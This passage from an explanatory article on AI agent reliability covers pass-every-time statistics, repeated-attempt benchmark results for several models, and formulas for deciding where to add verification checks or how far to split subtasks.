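*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and has an estimated pass⁸ of 2.2%. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that chance is 17% if the true success rate is 80%. The estimate is right on average over many sets of ten attempts, although a single set can be far off. Likewise, zero successes don't prove that success is impossible, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

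Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each of their 507 office tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 attempts | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

If every task were equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would solve only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually solved 47.5%, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A scaffold could benefit from that 89.4% only if something could recognise the successful attempt and undo the others.

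The ranking of models can change depending on whether they must solve a task at least once or on every attempt. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, Opus solved 68% of the tasks at least once, compared with 76% for Gemini and 80% for Grok. But Opus solved 24% of them all eight times, compared with 0% for Gemini and 4% for Grok. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores drop by a factor of two to three when they must succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

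### Where to add checks and when to stop splitting

In the simple model, adding a check and one retry to a single step multiplies the whole task's success rate by 1 + (1 − *p*)(*c* − *α*). Let *S* be the task's success rate without that check, *V* the value of a success, and *k* the cost of the check and any extra attempts. The check is worth adding when

$$V\,S\,(1-p)(c-\alpha) > k$$

Suppose success is worth $10, and a check catches 80% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate. Checking one step of the 20-step task is then worth 13 cents. If that step works only 70% of the time, the check is worth 59 cents. Checks also make each other more valuable. If the other 19 steps already have checks, checking an ordinary step is worth 27 cents instead of 13, because the rest of the task is more likely to succeed.

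The formula doesn't account for how the harm from an error depends on where it happens. An unnoticed early error wastes all the work after it, so it helps to check steps that many later ones depend on. A wrong commit action can do more harm than a failed task, so it also helps to check just before one. A retry is more useful if the agent first gets new information, such as which precondition failed, because otherwise it may repeat the mistake.

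Splitting a subtask into smaller pieces adds steps, so each piece has to be more reliable than the original. Let *q* be the chance that a piece succeeds and *h* the chance that its hand-over includes everything it needs. Splitting a subtask into *m* pieces helps only if

$$(q\,h)^m > p$$

For example, a subtask that succeeds 90% of the time might be split into three pieces that each succeed 98% of the time. If 99% of the hand-overs are complete, the three pieces together succeed 91% of the time, slightly more often than the original subtask. If only 98% are complete, they succeed 89% of the time, slightly less often than the original.

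In the second case, a check that catches 80% of errors in each piece and allows one retry raises success to 97%. The same check on the unsplit subtask would also give 97%, so splitting helps if the smaller pieces have end conditions that a program can test and the whole subtask doesn't.

Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions the same and found no single best number to do per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns than with fewer large ones. Gemma 3 12B did best with the smallest and largest turns and badly with sizes in between. A designer therefore can't assume that the smallest steps are the most reliable, and has to test different sizes with the model that will do the work.
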